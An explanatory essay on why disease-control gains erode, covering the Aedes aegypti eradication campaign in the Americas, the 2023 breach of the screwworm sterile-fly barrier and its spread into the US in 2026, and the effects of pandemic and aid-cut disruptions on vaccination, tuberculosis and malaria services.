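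Aedes aegypti came to the Americas from Africa, probably on slave ships. Yellow fever killed about a tenth of Philadelphia's 40,000 people in 1793. Dengue, once known as break-bone fever, kills a far smaller share of its victims but can leave survivors very weak.

*Aedes aegypti* breeds almost entirely in artificial containers such as tyres, buckets, tin cans and flower pots (Pratt and Littig, 1967, *Handbook of General Information on Aedes aegypti Eradication*). The female lays her eggs on the inside wall, at or just above the waterline. The eggs dry out and hatch when water covers them again, and the cycle can take as little as ten days. Inspectors who go from house to house and empty, treat or remove every container can therefore reach nearly all the mosquitoes in a town. Malaria mosquitoes breed in pools and riverbeds, which are much harder to search.

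The eggs also make the mosquito hard to keep out. Some survive for more than six months without water, and a few hatch after a year. A load of old tyres can carry them to another country, where they hatch after the first rain.

In the 1930s Fred Soper, an American who directed Brazil's yellow fever service, noticed that his inspectors were finding no mosquitoes in town after town. *Could we/should we eradicate mosquitoes?* (Stepan, 2022) describes how this changed Soper's aims. Researchers had just learned that forest monkeys carry yellow fever, so nobody could eradicate the disease. But if the cities had no *Aedes aegypti*, a person who caught yellow fever in the forest could not start an urban epidemic.

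Earlier campaigns had stopped yellow fever in cities by reducing the share of houses with mosquito larvae to 5% or less. Soper objected that authorities always relaxed control once cases fell, and that the disease then came back. Removing every mosquito would cost more at first, but cities could then save money by stopping control for good, provided the mosquito was gone everywhere. The campaign called clearing a country or the hemisphere "eradication", though the correct term is "elimination". The mosquito would have survived in Africa and Asia, so ports and airports would still have needed inspection even after complete success in the Americas.

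### The hemispheric campaign

In October 1947 PAHO's governing council adopted Brazil's proposal to clear the mosquito from the Americas. The proposal was meant to end urban yellow fever, and the resolution did not mention dengue, according to a 1997 PAHO report, *The feasibility of eradicating Aedes aegypti in the Americas*. Soper became PAHO's director the same year.

National programmes inspected every building in infested areas and sprayed DDT in and around breeding sites. Their staff were separate from the ordinary health services and worked under military-style discipline, with supervisors who checked the inspectors' work. Householders often had to admit the inspectors or pay a fine.

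Brazil eliminated its last known source of *Aedes aegypti* in April 1955, and PAHO declared the country free of the mosquito in 1958. *The "Good Neighbor Policy for yellow fever"* (Magalhães and Maio, 2022) reports that PAHO had certified 15 countries and territories as free of it by mid-1962. According to the 1997 report, 18 mainland countries and several islands had cleared the mosquito by then, and only three more countries or territories did so later.

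Dengue also became rare, although this had not been the aim. A Caribbean epidemic in 1963–64 caused at least 30,000 cases, about 27,000 of them in Puerto Rico, where the mosquito had never been eradicated.

### The United States and other uncleared countries

The mosquito also remained in Cuba, Venezuela and several Caribbean countries. Jamaica, Haiti and the Dominican Republic suspended their programmes, and mosquitoes turned out to be resistant to DDT, first in Trinidad and then in Puerto Rico.

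American health officials saw little reason to take part. The United States had not had a yellow fever epidemic since 1905, there were no infected monkeys in its forests, and it could rely on a good vaccine. But the virus was present in Mexico's forests, so mosquitoes that crossed the border from Texas could do more harm in Mexico than they did in the United States.

In 1956 Mexico's health secretary proposed that Mexico and the United States attack the mosquito along their border at the same time. The US Surgeon General avoided the question. Mexico then suspended its programme because it saw almost no way to keep out mosquitoes from the United States, and resumed only in 1958 after new yellow fever cases.

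PAHO certified Mexico free of Aedes aegypti in September 1963. Mexico's health secretary marked the occasion by giving the US Surgeon General "the last two Aedes aegypti mosquitoes in Mexico", set in plastic. The mosquito reappeared on the Mexican side of the US border that same month.

By then the US government had promised to act, largely to improve relations with Latin America after the Cuban Revolution. A House committee refused the first request for $5 million because yellow fever was not an urgent American problem, then approved $2.8 million under political pressure. Work began in 1964. The mosquito lived in parts of ten southern states, and in March 1967 the programme was still not operating in four of them.

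Crews sprayed yards and outdoor containers but did not search for breeding sites inside houses, because many Americans would not let them in. In 1968 three PAHO specialists inspected the programme and found no concrete sign that it had cleared the mosquito from any major area. The US government ended the programme after spending $54 million over four years. American officials cited the cost, legal challenges and growing opposition to DDT. CDC director David Sencer argued that the country could not get rid of the mosquito at a reasonable price and should spend the money on research, surveillance and help during epidemics.

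### How the mosquito returned

The countries below had all cleared the mosquito. The dates for French Guiana come from *Recent Epidemiological Trends of Dengue in the French Territories of the Americas*, and the others from Magalhães and Maio.

| Country or territory | Cleared or certified | Mosquito found again |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1958 | 1967 |
| French Guiana | 1958 | By 1964 |
| Honduras | 1959 | By 1969 |
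| El Salvador | 1960 | By 1966 |
| Mexico | 1963 | 1963 |

French Guiana had a dengue outbreak in 1965, only a year after health workers identified the mosquito there again. In Brazil, the gap between the mosquito's return and an outbreak was much longer. *Dengue: 30 years of cases in an endemic area* reports that the mosquito turned up in Belém in 1967 and in São Luís in 1968. Brazil had eliminated both infestations by 1973. The mosquito appeared in Salvador in 1976 and in Rio de Janeiro in 1977, and this time it spread to other states. A dengue epidemic struck Boa Vista, in the far north, in 1981–82, and a larger one began in Rio in 1986.

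The mosquitoes that recolonised Brazil probably came from several places. *Genetic Diversity of Brazilian Aedes aegypti* finds two main groups in the country, one related to mosquitoes in Venezuela and probably further north, the other to mosquitoes in the Caribbean. These origins match the places that had never eliminated the mosquito. Soper blamed the United States for reinfesting Mexico, but a successful US programme would probably not have kept the mosquito out of Brazil while Venezuela and the Caribbean islands remained infested.

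Trade and travel spread the mosquito's eggs. Hotez (2016) reports in *Zika in the United States of America and a Fateful 1969 Decision* that the United States probably exported the mosquito to tropical countries partly through its trade in used tyres. The cities it reached had more breeding sites than before. *Dengue Reborn* describes how the mosquito breeds in discarded bottles, plastic packaging and tyres, and in the tanks where people without a regular water supply store water. Resistance also made DDT less useful against new infestations.

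Meanwhile, according to the 1997 PAHO report, most cleared countries let their surveillance weaken until it could no longer detect small infestations. When inspectors did find one, the response was often slow because a central office had to direct it. Central direction had worked well for clearing whole countries but was less suited to dealing quickly with a few infested streets.

### Dependence on the least committed neighbour

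Houses and containers in countries cleared of Aedes aegypti still suited the mosquito as well as ever, so one imported batch of eggs could start a new population. By the importation formula, an imported case of a disease leads to few others in a country where the disease's R is well below 1, but cleared countries had no such protection against the mosquito.

Suppose ten infestations arrive each year and inspectors have a 95% chance of catching each one before it spreads. The chance of catching all of them is 60% over one year, but only 8% over five years. If most of the neighbours clear the mosquito and arrivals fall to one a year, the chance rises to 77% over five years, but it is only 36% over 20 years. Given enough time, one uncleared neighbour can therefore cause a reinfestation even if all the others have cleared the mosquito.

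The countries that could do the most to protect others did not always have the most to gain. For the United States, clearing the mosquito meant paying to protect other countries from a disease that Americans no longer caught. Its refusal to do this also made other countries' spending less worthwhile, as Mexico concluded in 1956. PAHO members passed resolutions reaffirming their commitment in every year but one between 1958 and 1972, but these did not make any government pay for inspectors, all while the mosquito was returning to one country after another.

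After a country was cleared of *Aedes aegypti*, inspectors had to keep searching houses where they almost never found the mosquito. There was also little disease to justify the expense. Soper's *Unfinished Business with Yellow Fever* dates the last continuous spread of urban yellow fever in the Americas to 1934, thirteen years before the hemispheric campaign began. Stepan describes growing fatigue among participating countries. In 1970 a French delegate to PAHO asked when anyone could call eradication complete if a few mosquitoes could restart an infestation.

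### The return of epidemic dengue

Cases of severe dengue rose sharply soon after the mosquito had spread. Countries in the Americas reported 60 cases of dengue haemorrhagic fever, a form that causes bleeding, between 1968 and 1980. They reported 37,030 between 1981 and 1985, starting with an epidemic in Cuba.

The table gives reported cases of all forms of dengue in the region. The figures up to 2007 come from *Dengue: an escalating public health problem in Latin America*, the 2024 total from PAHO's *Epidemiological Update for Dengue, Chikungunya and Zika in 2024* (2026), and the 2025 total from a PAHO update of February 2026. The 2026 count comes from the Jamaica Gleaner's *PAHO urges Caribbean to prepare for dengue, chikungunya rise* (2026).

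| Period | Reported cases | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 1,033,417 | 103,000 |
| 1990s | 2,725,405 | 273,000 |
| 2000–2007 | 4,759,007 | 595,000 |
| 2024 | 13,063,434 | 13.1 million |
| 2025 | 4,459,521 | 4.5 million |
| 2026, to mid-September | 1.69 million | Year incomplete |

The 2024 dengue epidemic was the largest on record and killed more than 8,400 people, according to the Jamaica Observer (2026). Deaths fell to 2,207 in 2025, and PAHO had counted 571 in 2026 by mid-September. Cases by then were 58% lower than a year earlier, but they had begun to rise again in the Andes, Central America and the Caribbean. Dengue comes in waves, so two years of decline are weak evidence of better control.

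Most of these cases are only suspected. According to PAHO, laboratories had confirmed 30% of the 2026 total by mid-August. Better reporting and population growth explain part of the long-term increase, but the region's population has less than doubled since 1980.

The mosquito's return made the epidemics possible but does not explain their full size. It was back in nearly every country by the mid-1990s, and even the 2025 total was 16 times the yearly average for the 1990s. Growing cities and more travel must have caused much of the later increase. The mosquito also spread two viruses that were new to the region, chikungunya from 2013 and Zika soon afterwards. Zika can cause severe brain damage in babies whose mothers catch it during pregnancy.

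### Was eradication attainable?

Stepan thinks eradication was an unrealistic goal from the start. Between 1946 and 1950, a campaign on Sardinia used thousands of tons of DDT against a native malaria mosquito. Malaria disappeared, but the mosquito survived. In the Caribbean, *Aedes aegypti* also bred in holes high in trees, beyond the reach of crews who treated only the areas around houses. The methods also depended on compulsion. Soper, who had worked under Brazil's authoritarian president Getúlio Vargas, thought that "if you have democracy, you cannot have eradication".

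Hotez argues that the Latin American programmes had proved eradication feasible with enough money and commitment, and that the United States wasted its chance between 1965 and 1969. Soper agreed, and in a 1969 letter to a medical journal he objected to recommendations to abandon the campaigns.

The record clearly supports Hotez about individual countries, since 21 countries and territories cleared the mosquito. Chile and Uruguay were still free of it in the mid-1990s, more than 30 years after PAHO certified them, although their cooler climate may have helped. The US programme failed, but it left out the indoor inspections that had worked elsewhere, so its failure is poor evidence that the mosquito was impossible to remove. It better shows how hard it would have been to get every government and household to cooperate. The campaign needed all of them, and several governments had dropped out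 before the United States started.

Completing eradication might have been cheaper than decades of control, but nobody knows what it would have cost. The $54 million that the United States spent on eradication would have been worth about $245 million in 1995, when countries in the region spent about $104 million on dengue control.

The stronger criticism is that cleared countries let inspection lapse. Brazil removed the mosquito a second time in 1973, so a country that searched carefully could reverse a reinfestation even with infested neighbours. Continued inspection would probably have delayed the return in many places, whether or not the hemisphere could ever be cleared, though it is less certain that inspectors could have kept up as cities grew. Stepan favours keeping mosquito numbers low instead of trying to eradicate them. The old target of 5% of houses infested was enough to stop yellow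 fever, but dengue may require a lower one.

PAHO gave up the goal of eradicating *Aedes aegypti* in 1985, then reconsidered it as dengue spread. In 1996, eight of the twelve members of an expert group thought it feasible to draft a new eradication plan. The other four pointed to the lack of a proven strategy, the difficulty of reaching every building and doubts about international commitment. Of 28 countries that answered a PAHO survey, only Cuba said it had enough money for eradication. Most wanted local authorities to run any new programme, although no country had ever cleared the mosquito that way. Brazil's attempt failed because of poor coordination, according to *Managing and controlling diseases transmitted by Aedes mosquitoes*, and in 2002 the country adopted a national programme to control dengue instead.

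## How screwworm crossed the sterile-fly barrier

The New World screwworm once lived from the southern United States to central Argentina. Governments cleared it from North and Central America by releasing sterile flies. Unlike the countries that had cleared *Aedes aegypti*, they then maintained a permanent barrier of sterile flies over eastern Panama, which kept the South American population out for nearly two decades. The barrier failed in 2023, and by November 2026 screwworm was spreading in three US states.

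### How sterile flies suppress wild ones

A female screwworm can lay up to 500 eggs at a time in an open wound, according to *Of cattle and humans*, a review of the parasite's return. A tick bite is a large enough wound. *Human Myiasis Resulting from Reemergence of Cochliomyia hominivorax Screwworm, Mexico, 2025–2026* reports that the eggs hatch within a day and the maggots eat living tissue for five to seven days before dropping to the soil to become flies. Without treatment, the host can die. In warm, humid weather, the cycle can take as little as two to three weeks. Ranchers can treat their cattle but not the deer and other wild animals that also carry the maggots.

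The sterile insect technique targets the fly's reproduction. A factory rears screwworms by the million and exposes them to radiation as pupae, the stage between maggot and fly. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas A&M advances faster, safer sterilization of New World screwworm* (2026) names cobalt-60 as a traditional source of the radiation. The males that emerge are sterile but can still search for females and mate. Wild females normally mate only once, so one that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that never hatch.

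The method works only if sterile males sufficiently outnumber wild ones. Suppose each female that mates with a fertile male leaves five daughters and five sons that survive to breed. If there are s sterile males for every wild male, and females choose among them at random, a share 1/(1 + s) of females get a fertile mate. The wild population is then multiplied in each generation by

5/(1 + s).

The wild population shrinks if there are more than four sterile males per wild male (s > 4) and halves if there are nine. The table shows two wild populations under the same programme, which releases 9 million sterile males every generation.

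| Generation | Wild males, smaller infestation | Wild males, larger infestation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 3,750,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 5,500,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 10,500,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 28,200,000 |

In the smaller infestation, the ratio of sterile to wild males rises as wild flies become rarer, so the decline accelerates. In the larger one, the ratio starts at only 3 to 1 and falls as the wild population grows. A factory that can eliminate an infestation of fewer than 2.25 million wild males cannot stop a larger one, which will grow until hosts or weather limit it.

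The quality of the sterile flies matters as much as their number. If a sterile male is only half as likely as a wild one to win a mate, the dividing line falls to 1.125 million. Spreading the same flies over three times as much infested land cuts the ratio of sterile to wild flies by two-thirds.

### From the United States to Panama

The campaign to clear screwworm from North and Central America began in 1957, and the review *The New World Screwworm in the United States* dates the elimination of established US populations to 1966. But screwworms were still breeding in Mexico, and the barrier of sterile flies ran along a border more than 3,000 kilometres long. In 1972 the United States recorded 95,000 cases (Charles, 2026, *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*).

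The United States and Mexico set up a joint commission to move their barrier to southern Mexico's Isthmus of Tehuantepec, which is about 200 kilometres across, because a shorter barrier needs fewer sterile flies. East Foundation's *A U.S. Mexico Partnership Beat Screwworms. Why Are They Back* (2026) reports that the two countries opened a factory in nearby Chiapas in 1976 that made up to 500 million flies a week. Accounts differ on whether Mexico eliminated screwworm in 1991 or 2003. Belize and Guatemala had their last cases in the 1990s, and the programme eventually moved the barrier to the Darién Gap, the forest between Panama and Colombia.

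In 2006 the United States and Panama opened a smaller plant at Pacora in Panama. APHIS, the animal-health service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), estimates that maintaining the barrier takes 20 million pupae a week. The plant could increase its output to 100 million a week in an outbreak.

*The sterile insect technique used as a barrier control against reinfestation* (2020) simulates mosquitoes mathematically and shows that releases of sterile insects can stop a reinvasion if they cover a wide enough band. *Sustainable vector/pest control using the permanent Sterile Insect Technique* (2019), also using a mathematical model, finds that releases must continue indefinitely to hold an insect population below a set level. Screwworm remained common in South America, so Panama would need sterile flies for as long as that was true.

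Press reports before the breach put the barrier's running cost at about $15 million a year. In 2025 USDA estimated that the programme had saved the American cattle industry $2.3 billion a year, according to The Tico Times. USDA helps to run the programme and had reason to value it highly, but even a tenth of that saving would be about 15 times the running cost.

The reserve capacity was enough for a small emergency. When screwworm appeared among Key deer in Florida in 2016–17, officials used sterile flies to eliminate it before it spread widely.

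### The breach and the spread north

Panama usually detected about 25 screwworm cases a year. In 2023 it detected more than 6,500, and that July it declared a national emergency. Costa Rica also identified an outbreak in 2023. The parasite then spread through Nicaragua, Honduras, Guatemala, Belize and El Salvador, and by November 2024 it had reached southern Mexico.

Central America and Mexico had reported more than 148,000 animal cases by 20 January 2026 (North Dakota Department of Health and Human Services, *New World Screwworm*), about 185,000 by the first week of June (Center for Health Security factsheet, *New World Screwworm*, 2026) and more than 209,400 by late October (CDC, *New World Screwworm Outbreak*). New reports therefore slowed from roughly 8,000 a month to 5,000. Better control, the weather or less thorough reporting could explain the slowdown. The same countries had reported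 more than 2,850 human cases by October.

USDA confirmed the first US animal case on 3 June 2026, in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas. Five days later it found the parasite in a dog in New Mexico. Arizona had its first case in October.

All counts below are USDA's. The June and July figures come from the Swine Health Information Center's *USDA Confirms New World Screwworm Detections in Texas and New Mexico* (2026) and High Plains Journal's *Texas confirms additional New World screwworm livestock cases*. The next two come from Gibbs's *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (2026), and the mid-November figure comes from The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026). The last row adds the more than 100 cases Charles reports for November to the 86 confirmed before then.

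| Date in 2026 | Total confirmed US animal cases |
|---|---|
| 3 June | 1 |
| 9 June | 6 |
| 29 July | 42 |
| 29 October | About 75 |
| 6 November | 116 |
| 16 November | 139 |
| 30 November | More than 186 |

USDA confirmed fewer than ten cases in August and September combined. In *Deadly Screwworm Spreads Fast With Milder Weather Fueling Resurgence*, Peng and Rosenthal (2026) report that entomologists attribute the low count to heat rather than successful control. Screwworm flies move and breed less above 100°F (38°C), and Texas and New Mexico were that hot for much of July and August. Caleb Hubbard of New Mexico State University recalled that specialists were relieved when summer ended with so few cases. Autumn then brought the warm, humid weather that suits the fly.

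Monthly cases tripled from October to November. If local breeding accounts for the whole rise and a generation takes two to three weeks, each generation was about twice as large as the one before. Some of the increase probably came from closer searching and from flies or infested animals arriving from Mexico, which still had more than 1,500 active cases.

The case count also misses infested wildlife that nobody examines. Of the 116 cases on 6 November, USDA classed 60 as inactive, but Gibbs notes that this means only that the animal itself needs no further measures. The surrounding area may still have flies. No person had become infested within the United States by then, and the outbreak was tiny compared with the one in 1972.

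### Why the barrier failed

The evidence is much better on how screwworm moved north than on why it got through Panama in the first place.

Cattle movement is the best-supported explanation for the spread. Anna Bagwell, manager of the APHIS screwworm programme, told Salon (*We once rid the US of this nasty parasite*, 2025) that the flies don't travel far on their own and that people had contributed by moving infested animals, often illegally. Smugglers take cattle along well-known routes from Nicaragua through Honduras and Guatemala into Mexico. Officials in Honduras and Mexico first detected the parasite in illegally imported horses and cattle. A truck can carry maggots past hundreds of kilometres of sterile flies, so smuggling livestock through even a well-supplied barrier weakens it.

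Smuggling alone doesn't explain why 2023 was different. Bagwell also pointed to new farms in areas that had been part of the barrier, and to more cattle moving into those areas. Forest with few farm animals offers the fly fewer hosts, so clearing it for ranching would help screwworm breed inside the release zone. This could plausibly have weakened the barrier gradually, but it's unclear how much of the jump in cases it caused.

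Some entomologists suspect that the sterile flies had become less effective. Factory colonies breed for many generations in trays, where food is plentiful and flies don't need to search for mates. Flies that do well there may compete badly in a forest. In the worked example, halving the males' mating success has the same effect as halving the number released, but it would not change the factory's output figures. This would explain how the barrier could fail while the plant was still running. The case for this explanation so far rests mainly on expert judgement. Stronger evidence would come from testing how often wild females from the outbreak area accept factory males, or how many egg masses fail to hatch where crews release sterile flies.

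The Tico Times reports that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted sterile-fly work across Central America. Missed inspections or releases could have let small infestations establish themselves. But detections rose sharply only in 2023, later than this explanation would suggest. At the pace of the American surge in November 2026, one missed infestation would lead to a thousand in little over six months. A gap in 2020 could still have started the outbreak if early growth was much slower or inspectors missed most cases, but the link remains unproven.

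American politicians have mostly argued about the response. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins blames the Biden administration for neglecting screwworm and for border policies that she says let infested cattle move north. Democrats blame staff cuts at USDA in early 2025. *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026) describes both positions. The parasite reached Mexico before the cuts, which makes them an unlikely cause of the breach, though they could have weakened later work. Record numbers of migrants crossed the Darién Gap in 2023, but specialists see no connection between US immigration policy and the illegal cattle trade.

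There is good evidence that extra capacity to produce sterile flies came late. Panama declared its emergency in July 2023, but no second factory opened until June 2026. When APHIS moved its releases to Mexico in February 2025, three months after the parasite arrived there, the Panama plant was still the only one supplying flies. Construction of the Texas plant did not begin until April 2026. Starting construction earlier would have made more flies available, though entomologists doubt that closer monitoring as late as 2025 could have done more than slow the advance.

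### Too few flies for a wider front

The large Chiapas factory had closed by the time of the breach. APHIS (2025) described the Panama plant as the only one then operating in North America. Closing the older factory looked sensible while the barrier held, because 20 million flies a week were enough to maintain it and Panama could produce five times as many.

Experts now estimate that eradication would take 500 to 700 million sterile flies a week, 25 to 35 times the output that maintained the barrier, so a fivefold reserve is far too small. The flies would have to cover much more land, since Mexico alone is about 26 times the size of Panama. They would also have to outnumber an established wild population in each infested area, whereas at the barrier they had to outnumber only the flies that came up from Colombia.

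The shortage forces USDA to choose where to use its flies. By late 2025, Panama was producing at its maximum and aircraft were releasing the flies over southern Mexico, while a new dispersal centre in Tampico served detections further north. After the parasite reached Texas, USDA was reportedly releasing only 4 to 8 million flies a week in the infested counties, and most of the rest went to northern Mexico. Concentrating flies near the border protects American ranchers in the short run but leaves fewer for other infested areas. In late November, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported that the shortage was still hampering the response.

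Two new plants are meant to close the gap. USDA (2026) originally planned to start production in Texas in November 2027. The Kansas Livestock Association's *USDA Expects NWS Sterile Fly Production Facility In Texas To Open Early* (2026) reports that USDA moved the opening up to spring, and Charles gives the month as April.

| Plant | Opening | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|
| Pacora, Panama | 2006 | About 100 million |
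| Metapa, Mexico | Late June 2026 | 60–100 million when fully running |
| Moore Air Base, Texas | April 2027 (planned) | 100 million by the end of 2027, 300 million by the end of 2028 |

The shortage of sterile flies will therefore not necessarily end when the Texas plant opens. If every plant meets its target, combined output will reach 260–300 million flies a week at the end of 2027 and 460–500 million a week at the end of 2028. Even the higher figure barely reaches the bottom of the range experts consider necessary. The number needed could also rise if the parasite spreads to more states, or fall if cold winters shrink its range.

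USDA is paying $21 million towards the Metapa plant, a converted fruit-fly factory. Rollins obtained $1.3 billion in emergency funding for the whole response, enough to run the barrier for more than 80 years at its earlier cost. The comparison is imperfect because some of that money buys factories that will last. But a larger reserve in Panama, or a second plant kept ready to restart, would have paid for itself by preventing just one such emergency in several decades, provided the extra flies could have stopped the outbreak. That is doubtful if the factory strain had lost its vigour.

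Sterilising the flies with electron beams may make factories easier to build and run, though they would still have to rear just as many flies. The beams use ordinary electricity and avoid the security and transport problems of radioactive cobalt. Researchers at Texas A&M have had early success with them.

### The dispute over relying on sterile flies

Texas Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller, a Republican, argues that USDA depends too heavily on sterile flies, calling this an "ineffective approach" (Flynn, *Sunday Edition*, 2026). He has pressed for poisoned bait that kills adult flies, a method used in earlier screwworm campaigns.

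The sterile-fly technique helped clear screwworm from the United States, Mexico and Central America, which is strong evidence that it works. But that campaign used a factory that made up to 500 million flies a week. Miller's criticism is more convincing as an objection to relying on the technique while output is about a fifth of that.

Each method could also make the other more effective. In the worked example, 9 million sterile males are too few to suppress a population with 3 million wild males, but they would be enough if bait first killed a third of the wild flies. Crews would have to time and place the bait carefully, because it could also poison the sterile flies. Birenbaum reports that some of the technologies officials want to combine with sterile flies are not ready and others are disputed.

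Until more sterile flies are available, containment depends more on inspections and limits on animal movement. By mid-November Texas was restricting the movement of livestock and pets in all or part of 31 counties. Such restrictions forced shelters to put thousands of dog and cat adoptions on hold in August. Texas A&M economists estimate that a large outbreak could cost the state's cattle industry $2.1 billion.

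USDA is meanwhile reopening the border to Mexican cattle, which it had banned because of screwworm. APHIS (2026) lists four ports with opening dates between 24 August and 30 November, under an import protocol agreed with Mexico. Some ranchers want the shipments halted again, but USDA has refused. The American surge began about two months after imports resumed, but the weather also became more favourable to the fly over the same period, so the timing alone does not show that imported cattle contributed.

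## When many programmes are interrupted at once

The COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted sterile-fly work in Central America, also interrupted vaccination, tuberculosis clinics and malaria campaigns across much of the world. Five years later, the United States and other donors abruptly cut foreign health aid. Neither disruption happened because a disease had become rare, so both can serve as natural experiments, in which researchers observe what follows when an outside event changes the control effort. They are imperfect experiments because the pandemic also changed how often people met, and many governments replaced some of the lost aid.

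### Services during the pandemic

In 2020, parents stayed away from clinics, lockdowns stopped transport, and health ministries moved staff to COVID-19 work. The 2025 figures below come from UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) and Smith (2026), in *WHO report*. The earlier figures are estimates and counts that the WHO and UNICEF published closer to the time. DTP is the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

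| Measure | 2019 | Worst year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants with three DTP doses | 86% | 81% (2021) | 85% |
| Infants with a first measles dose | 86% | 81% (2021) | 84% |
| Infants with no DTP dose | 13 million | 18 million (2021) | 13.5 million |
| People newly diagnosed with tuberculosis | 7.1 million | 5.8 million (2020) | 8.4 million |

The agencies revise their vaccination estimates every year, so a difference of one point means little, but the five-point fall was real. Countries also postponed mass measles campaigns, which reach children whom clinics have missed. At the end of 2020, the WHO counted 24 postponed campaigns that should have covered more than 93 million people.

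Tuberculosis clinics diagnosed 18% fewer people in 2020 than in 2019, and diagnoses did not exceed the 2019 level until 2022. The Global Fund (2025), the largest international funder of tuberculosis programmes in poorer countries, says recovery took four years. The WHO estimated 69,000 more malaria deaths in 2020 than in 2019, and attributed 47,000 to disrupted services and the rest to a change in how it calculates deaths.

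### Why the harm was delayed or hidden

Reported measles cases fell by more than 80% between 2019 and 2020, even though fewer children were getting the vaccine. Part of the fall was to be expected, because 2019 had been an epidemic year that left many children immune. Distancing and travel restrictions also cut transmission.

Suppose 6% of a population is unprotected against measles and R0 is 15, so that R is 0.9. Two years of missed vaccinations raise the unprotected share to 8%, which would normally push R to 1.2. If distancing prevents 40% of infectious contacts, R is 0.72 and measles keeps declining while the number of unprotected children grows. Once people mix normally again, R rises to 1.2. The number of countries with large or disruptive outbreaks rose from 33 in 2022 to 60 in 2024, several years after the vaccinations were missed.

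Some of the apparent decline in measles came from reduced testing. In 2020, laboratories received fewer measles samples than in any year for over a decade. The effect is clearer for tuberculosis. The WHO estimated that about 10 million people fell ill with it in both 2019 and 2020, but reported cases fell by almost a fifth because the share who were diagnosed dropped from about 70% to under 60%.

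Reported cases were lowest in the year when control was weakest, because patients went undiagnosed. Those patients went on infecting others, many of whom would fall ill only later. The estimated number of new cases rose after 2020 and did not start falling again until 2024, according to UN News' *TB cases fall for first time since pandemic* (2025).

### Early forecasts and the outcome

In April 2020 the WHO published a worst-case scenario for malaria in sub-Saharan Africa. If every mosquito-net campaign stopped and access to effective drugs fell by 75%, about 769,000 people would die that year, twice as many as in 2018. The WHO later attributed 47,000 deaths to disruption, about an eighth of the increase in that scenario. Most net campaigns went ahead and access to treatment fell by much less than 75%, so the lower toll doesn't prove the model wrong. The forecast may even have helped to prevent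 the worst case, since the WHO used it to urge governments to keep the campaigns going.

The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance, forecast 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025, assuming a three-month lockdown and a ten-month recovery. The WHO later estimated almost half a million for 2020 to 2022, well below the forecast's pace, even though diagnoses had stayed below their 2019 level for longer than the forecast assumed. The comparison is loose because the later figures are also model estimates. Few poor countries record every cause of death, and researchers had to estimate the number of untreated patients in years when fewer people were being tested.

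### Which services recovered quickly

Countries distributed nearly three-quarters of the mosquito nets planned for 2020 by the end of that year. Many switched from crowded collection points to door-to-door delivery. Distributing nets suited an emergency because workers needed little training, visited each household once, and left a net that would usually last two or three years.

A bed net that arrives four months late leaves a family exposed for those months, but then protects them as well as one delivered on time. Missed measles doses are harder to make up because reopened clinics vaccinate the next group of infants, and someone has to go out and find the older children. According to CGTN Africa, 14.3 million infants received no vaccine in 2024, 1.4 million more than in 2019, so new gaps in vaccination were adding to the old ones. Tuberculosis services are the least likely to catch up fully,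 because treatment after a late diagnosis can still cure the patient but can't undo the infections passed on in the meantime.

Recovery was also uneven. First-dose DTP coverage in lower-income countries returned to its 2019 level of 88% in 2025, according to *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* from Gavi, the alliance that helps these countries buy vaccines. UNICEF reports that Africa, Europe and the Western Pacific were still below their 2019 levels. The Americas were above theirs, although the region had lost its measles elimination status because of clusters of unvaccinated children.

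### What stopped in 2025

On 20 January 2025 the US government paused foreign development aid for 90 days, and within days it ordered most existing projects to stop work. It soon issued waivers for life-saving services, but many projects could not restart because payments had stopped and staff had left. In March it announced it was cancelling 83% of the programmes run by USAID, its aid agency. USAID closed in July, and the State Department took over what remained.

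USAID had paid for tuberculosis health workers, patient support and searches for undiagnosed cases. CIDRAP's *WHO: Funding cuts threaten global progress against TB* reports that the US government ended 79% of the agency's tuberculosis awards in 2025. Because other funders continued to pay, international funding for tuberculosis fell only 14%, from $1.1 billion to $940 million. Affected countries raised their own spending from $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion.

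The increase was more than four times the loss, but it may not have reached the clinics that lost money. Large middle-income countries such as India and China account for much of the domestic spending, while the poorest countries depend more on donors. Of the 23 countries most exposed to changes in foreign funding, 13 increased their tuberculosis spending and ten did not.

### Measured effects by late 2026

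The first year of cuts produced no visible global setback for tuberculosis. Smith reports that countries diagnosed 79% of the people who fell ill in 2025, up from 78% the year before, and that estimated deaths fell 4% to 1.13 million. Katherine Floyd, who leads the WHO's tuberculosis monitoring, acknowledged that overall funding had fallen in some badly affected countries, but the reported data showed "no clear-cut negative impact" (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*).

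The number of diagnoses is the most useful of these figures. The pandemic cut it by 18% within a year, so a worldwide disruption of similar size in 2025 would have been obvious. A collapse in a few small countries could still be hidden in the total. The estimates of new illness and death are less reassuring, because they reflect missed treatment only after a delay.

Vaccination also improved in 2025, when coverage with three DTP doses rose by one percentage point and the number of infants with no dose fell by nearly 750,000. Large measles outbreaks affected 57 countries, slightly fewer than in 2024, but the UN warned that funding cuts, conflict and misinformation were allowing outbreaks to surge (Oman Observer, *UN warns of cracks in global immunisation system*, 2026).

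These results cover the period before the largest cut to vaccine funding. Gavi raised only about $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted for 2026 to 2030. Kate O'Brien, the WHO's head of immunisation, said in Health Policy Watch's *Global Reduction in Unvaccinated Children* that the cuts were not yet fully visible in the 2025 data and that the main concern was 2026 onwards.

National vaccination coverage also changes sharply for other reasons. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, first-dose measles coverage dropped 23 percentage points in one year, while Sudan raised its coverage by 22 points during a war. South Africa's first-dose DTP coverage has fallen 20 points since 2019, which O'Brien blames mainly on the country's own finances. Several of the declines seen in 2025 began before the cuts to foreign aid or had nothing to do with them.

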